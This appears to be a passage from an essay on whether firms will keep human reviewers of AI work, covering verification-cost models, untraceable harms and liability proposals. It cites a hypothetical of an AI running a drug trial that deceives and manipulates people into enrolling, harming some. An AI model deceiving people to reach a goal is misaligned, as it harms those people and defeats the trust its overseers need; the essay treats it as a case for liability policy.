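In this example, about 77% of firms that remove their people will avoid the $1 billion error for the next five years. Half will have had it after 13 to 14 years. A chief executive who expects to stay for five years will probably leave before the error happens, with a record of $50 million in savings.

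This is a serious problem for premise 4, because the firm's rivals have to survive in the meantime. If the defector passes its whole saving on to customers and a careful rival earning $8 million a year has to match its prices, the rival starts losing $2 million a year. It would have to bear those losses for more than a decade to have an even chance of seeing the defector fail.

The rival's managers may also wrongly conclude from other firms' experience that dismissing their people is safe. If three firms defect, there is a 46% chance that none of them has the error within five years. The managers would then know of three firms that dismissed their people, saved money and came to no harm.

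Rarer disasters are even harder to learn from. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion error has the same expected cost to society, but 95% of defectors would go five years without one. The firm with $100 million would expect to lose only $1 million a year.

The danger would be easier to see if more firms defected. If 100 firms removed their people and their risks were independent, about 23 would have the error within five years. But by then most of the industry might already have defected. If the firms all used the same AI model, their errors might happen at the same time, leaving no early failures for the others to learn from.

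### Cheap to automate, costly to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the work people can). They expect the cost of doing a task with AI to fall quickly, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly or even rises because checking depends on human time and experience.

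The simplest version of their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the two costs are:

**cost to automate = i / K**

**cost to verify = w × t / S**

Here K is computing power, including the knowledge that makes it useful, and w is the human wage. S is the stock of human experience, and t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good. Doubling K halves the cost of automating each task but does not change the cost of checking.

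A firm automates a task when AI costs less than the wage. It has a person check the result only if that costs less than B, the most it will spend on checking. This divides all work into four zones:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it |
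| **AI costs as much as the wage or more** | Human artisan zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work, and checking it costs too much |

The argument turns on the runaway risk zone, where

**cost to automate < w and cost to verify ≥ B**

As computing power grows, more tasks meet the first condition, and any task that takes years to judge still meets the second. Catalini and colleagues argue that using unchecked AI then becomes "privately rational" for firms, which keep the savings while everyone else bears much of the risk. One of their examples is an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on a rare risk that nobody notices until the fund collapses.

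Checking can also get more expensive over time. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and lose it at a constant rate. If routine work provides four fifths of new experience and AI takes over half of that work, experience eventually falls by 40%. At the same wage, checking then costs two thirds more. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence that there are fewer beginners, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become worse, so this part of the argument is still mostly a prediction.

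The model is theoretical, has not been fitted to data, and makes some strong assumptions. It takes wages, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. The simple version also uses the same budget for every task, though a real firm would presumably spend more on checking a dam design than a newsletter.

The most important assumption Catalini and colleagues make is probably that using AI to check AI will create false confidence, because both make the same mistakes. If firms can build automatic checks that fail independently, checking will get cheaper along with computing and the runaway risk zone will shrink. This already happens in some fields. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs, for example, as easy to verify.

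The condition for the runaway zone also leaves out what unchecked errors cost the firm. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an AI does it for $2, but the AI's unchecked errors cause an average of $300 of harm per task. If the firm bears a fifth of that harm, the AI costs it $62 per task and the firm automates. If the firm bears all of the harm, the AI costs it $302 and the firm keeps the person. In this example, unchecked automation is rational only if the firm bears less than about a third of the harm.

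Catalini and colleagues deal with this in an extension of their model, where a firm spends less on checking when it bears less of the harm, and only the minimum when it bears none. They therefore expect firms to keep paying experts in fields such as health care and finance, where failure is expensive for whoever causes it. Their model describes what happens when premise 3 is false, so it doesn't refute the reply.

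One of their historical examples, the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, even supports premise 3. Zillow Offers bought homes using a pricing model that turned out to overvalue them. Zillow owned the homes, so it bore the loss, and it closed the business. But having its own money at risk didn't make it careful enough beforehand.

### Harm that nobody can trace

A firm that can afford to pay for the harm it causes can still avoid paying if nobody can prove that it was responsible. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why safety has gone better in transport than on social media. After a crash, it is fairly easy to tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Even researchers disagree about how much harm social media recommendation algorithms do. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on these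 algorithms anyway, and regulators were slow to act.

Even a large and certain harm can be impossible to trace to individual victims. Imagine that 10 million people use an AI companion that raises each user's chance of depression from 5% to 5.1%. About 510,000 of them become depressed, 10,000 more than would have without the companion. For any one of the 510,000, the chance that the companion was the cause is about 2%, and a civil court normally requires the cause to be more likely than not. If statistics are the only evidence, all 510,000 would lose in court and the company would pay nothing. Hiring a reviewer who could have prevented the 10,000 extra cases would only have added to the company's costs.

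Errors in many automated decisions are harder to notice than a car crash. A rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software treated other applicants, and someone who gets slightly worse medical advice than a doctor would have given may never find out.

Yet being able to trace the harm isn't enough by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that several safety races ended once regulation made firms bear the costs, and in some of these the cause of the harm was already plain. One was over fire safety in the American garment industry of the early 20th century, where it was clear which factory was responsible when one burned down with workers inside.

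In the first decades of motoring, people likewise didn't think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility, and today's standards and expectations took about a century to develop. Self-driving firms therefore entered an industry where others had already largely settled who pays. A firm that uses AI for something new has no such history, so its position may be closer to that of the garment factories.

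Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that AI could be harder to regulate than these industries if firms adopt it very quickly, because regulators may then act too late. In April 2025 they had seen no example of this in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

### States, criminals and AI without an owner

Some actors hardly need to worry about courts or customers. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, favors liability as the main way to make AI safe but accepts that it does little to restrain governments. Sovereign immunity generally protects them from lawsuits. Even where a government waives it, taxpayers pay the damages, and officials tend to care more about political consequences than financial ones.

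Catalini and colleagues give a simple formula for competition between states:

**a state's security = its own AI capability − ψ × its rival's capability**

The larger ψ is, the more the state suffers from its rival's progress. If safety work slows progress, each state does best by neglecting safety, whatever the other does.

The formula leads to that conclusion because it includes no penalty for accidents. Under it, a state would neglect safety even if it had no rival and ψ were zero. Real governments lose something when their own citizens get hurt, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for a race in civilian AI. The formula fits better in war, where much of the harm falls on foreigners, or in countries where citizens can't punish their government for accidents.

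Criminals escape liability in another way, by not getting caught. Economists have often treated this as the same problem as being unable to pay, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two. A law that requires insurance may help when people can't pay, but it is useless against people nobody catches. A fraudster intends the victim's loss, so if an AI agent sends a million deceptive messages and bungles half of them, the fraudster loses some potential victims but owes nobody anything. A human who approved each message would only slow things down, so criminals are likely to be among the first to do without one.

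Collecting damages from foreign firms can be almost as hard. Weil points out that a court may be unable to do so if the developer has few assets in the country where the harm occurred, as already happens with many cyberattacks.

There may eventually be AI that nobody admits to owning. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated tax-filing service whose owner has become untraceable. It could take payments and run indefinitely, and it could undercut services with known owners because the government couldn't easily tax it. Its customers would have nobody to sue if it filed their taxes wrongly. Fagan suggests paying bounties to people who take control of such systems.

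These actors can also put pressure on careful ones. A bank that faces automated fraud at all hours may have to let its own AI block payments without waiting for an employee, and an army may feel it has to give its AI similar freedom against an enemy's drones. Either could do so without believing that unsupervised AI is safe or cheap.

### When errors become rare

Everything so far applies to AI that makes many mistakes. As the AI improves, the usual case for a human reviewer weakens, even for a firm that bears all its losses.

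Chess has gone furthest in this direction. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, human partners stopped adding anything to chess computers in about 2013. Yet in 2017 the former world champion Garry Kasparov still argued that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. Firms might likewise keep human reviewers for some years after they stop being useful, because managers still believe in them.

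Narayanan and Kapoor believe few other tasks resemble chess. The critique cites protein structure prediction as a counterexample, where humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. One example can't establish how common such tasks are, but it shows that people can be far below the achievable accuracy without knowing it.

A firm decides whether to keep human reviewers based on its own losses, and these include very little of the largest possible losses. As AI improves, the firm may therefore remove reviewers who could still catch errors, which is harder to defend than removing those with nothing left to catch.

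Consider a firm with $1 billion in assets that pays its reviewers $10 million a year. Without them, ordinary AI errors would cost the firm $30 million a year. The reviewers catch half, which saves $15 million, so the firm keeps them. They also halve the AI's annual chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, which would otherwise be one in 1,000. That protection is worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the firm, which can't lose more than its $1 billion.

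Suppose a better model cuts both risks to a third. The reviewers then save the firm about $5.2 million a year, roughly half of what they cost, so it dismisses them, even though they would still be worth almost $22 million to society. Before, the savings from catching ordinary errors had justified the cost of reviewers who also protected against the catastrophe, though nobody had planned it that way. With fewer ordinary errors to catch, the firm no longer has enough reason to employ the reviewers, and that protection is lost.

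The example may overstate how much reviewers catch, since people who almost never see an error may not catch half of the errors, ordinary or catastrophic. But after the improvement, reviewers would still be worth their cost to society if they stopped a third of the catastrophes, even if they caught no ordinary errors. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, even a firm that pays every claim against it could have a low internalised share.

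In Catalini and colleagues' model, too, a firm spends less on checking when its AI is better aligned, but more when it uses more AI. Total harm can rise even as each system gets safer. Suppose nobody checks 40% of AI work, and the share of that work that departs from what people wanted falls from 10% to 5%. If the amount of AI work grows tenfold over the same period, the harm from unchecked work grows fivefold.

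### Making defectors pay

If premise 3 is false because the law lets firms escape liability, changing the law might make it true. Weil's first proposal is strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI, which courts already apply to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Weil argues that negligence is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. It might ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the system at all.

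Under current law, a firm that has taken reasonable care may owe nothing for the errors that remain. Strict liability would close that gap, but it would not give a firm a reason to keep a reviewer who costs more than the errors they prevent. It also would not help with judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay full damages. Shavell found that such firms take less care under strict liability than under negligence.

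In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people who don't pay the developer. Ramakrishnan would extend it so that if an AI did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help people who can't see inside the system that harmed them.

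More troublingly, Ramakrishnan argues that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their findings may become evidence against them. The same fear could stop a firm from measuring how many errors its reviewers miss. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs. In an earlier article with two colleagues, Ramakrishnan called liability a "gap-filler" until such regulation exists. Weil (2024) rejected that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

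To deal with catastrophes that nobody could pay for, Weil proposes charging firms for near misses. Suppose an AI running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate these people, but the case also shows that its AI will deceive people to reach a goal, which might have led to much greater harm. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

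Suppose that in the example at the start of this section there are 20 near misses for every $1 billion error, or about one near miss a year. The court charges a twentieth of $1 billion, or $50 million, for each. The firm with $100 million can pay that at least once, and the expected charge is five times what it saves by removing its people. The charges also come early, since fewer than 1% of defectors would get through five years without one if near misses occur at random. In theory, the proposal repairs both premises 3 and 4.

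Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. If the largest insurable loss is $1 billion, the limits are $1 trillion and $10 billion.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and then award perhaps 50 times the actual damage. In the *Benavides* case, the punitive damages were less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and Tesla appealed. Firms might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that the damages should depend heavily on whether preventing that kind of small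 harm would also reduce the larger risk. Nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

A simpler remedy is to keep firms from taking risks they can't pay for. In the opening example, a law requiring $200 million in assets would be enough to change the defector's mind. A law requiring $1 billion of insurance could do the same, because an insurer would charge at least $50 million a year to cover a firm with no human decision-makers.

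*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that both measures can shut out small firms that ought to be in business. It also shows that insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and otherwise makes them less careful. Insurers currently know little about how their clients supervise AI, and some are excluding AI from their policies altogether.

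Weil would reduce the first problem by requiring more insurance for AI with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Catalini and colleagues suggest compulsory insurance or capital requirements that depend on risk. They would also require firms to report incidents and keep records that outsiders can audit, so that insurers have data for setting prices. Even so, they warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the effects of AI that approaches human ability in all areas.

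All these proposals need a legislature or a court to adopt them, and Weil's own examples show that legislatures sometimes limit liability instead. Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, and in 2005 it protected gun makers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. A government that wants its AI industry to win could do the same for AI developers. If one country imposed strict liability, developers might move to another, though they could still face lawsuits wherever they did harm.

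The remaining reply to premise 5 is that people will keep finding new and riskier uses for AI. If a system errs a tenth as often but makes decisions with ten times as much at stake, a reviewer who catches the same share of errors is worth as much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to continue adopting AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave people in charge of the newest and most dangerous work.

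This is plausible, but it protects human judgement in general rather than in any particular job. A loan officer's job is no safer because someone has to supervise AI in a power station. The argument also relies on governments more than markets, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that society "can and must" regulate these uses as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, and the new curbs on trading came only after it.
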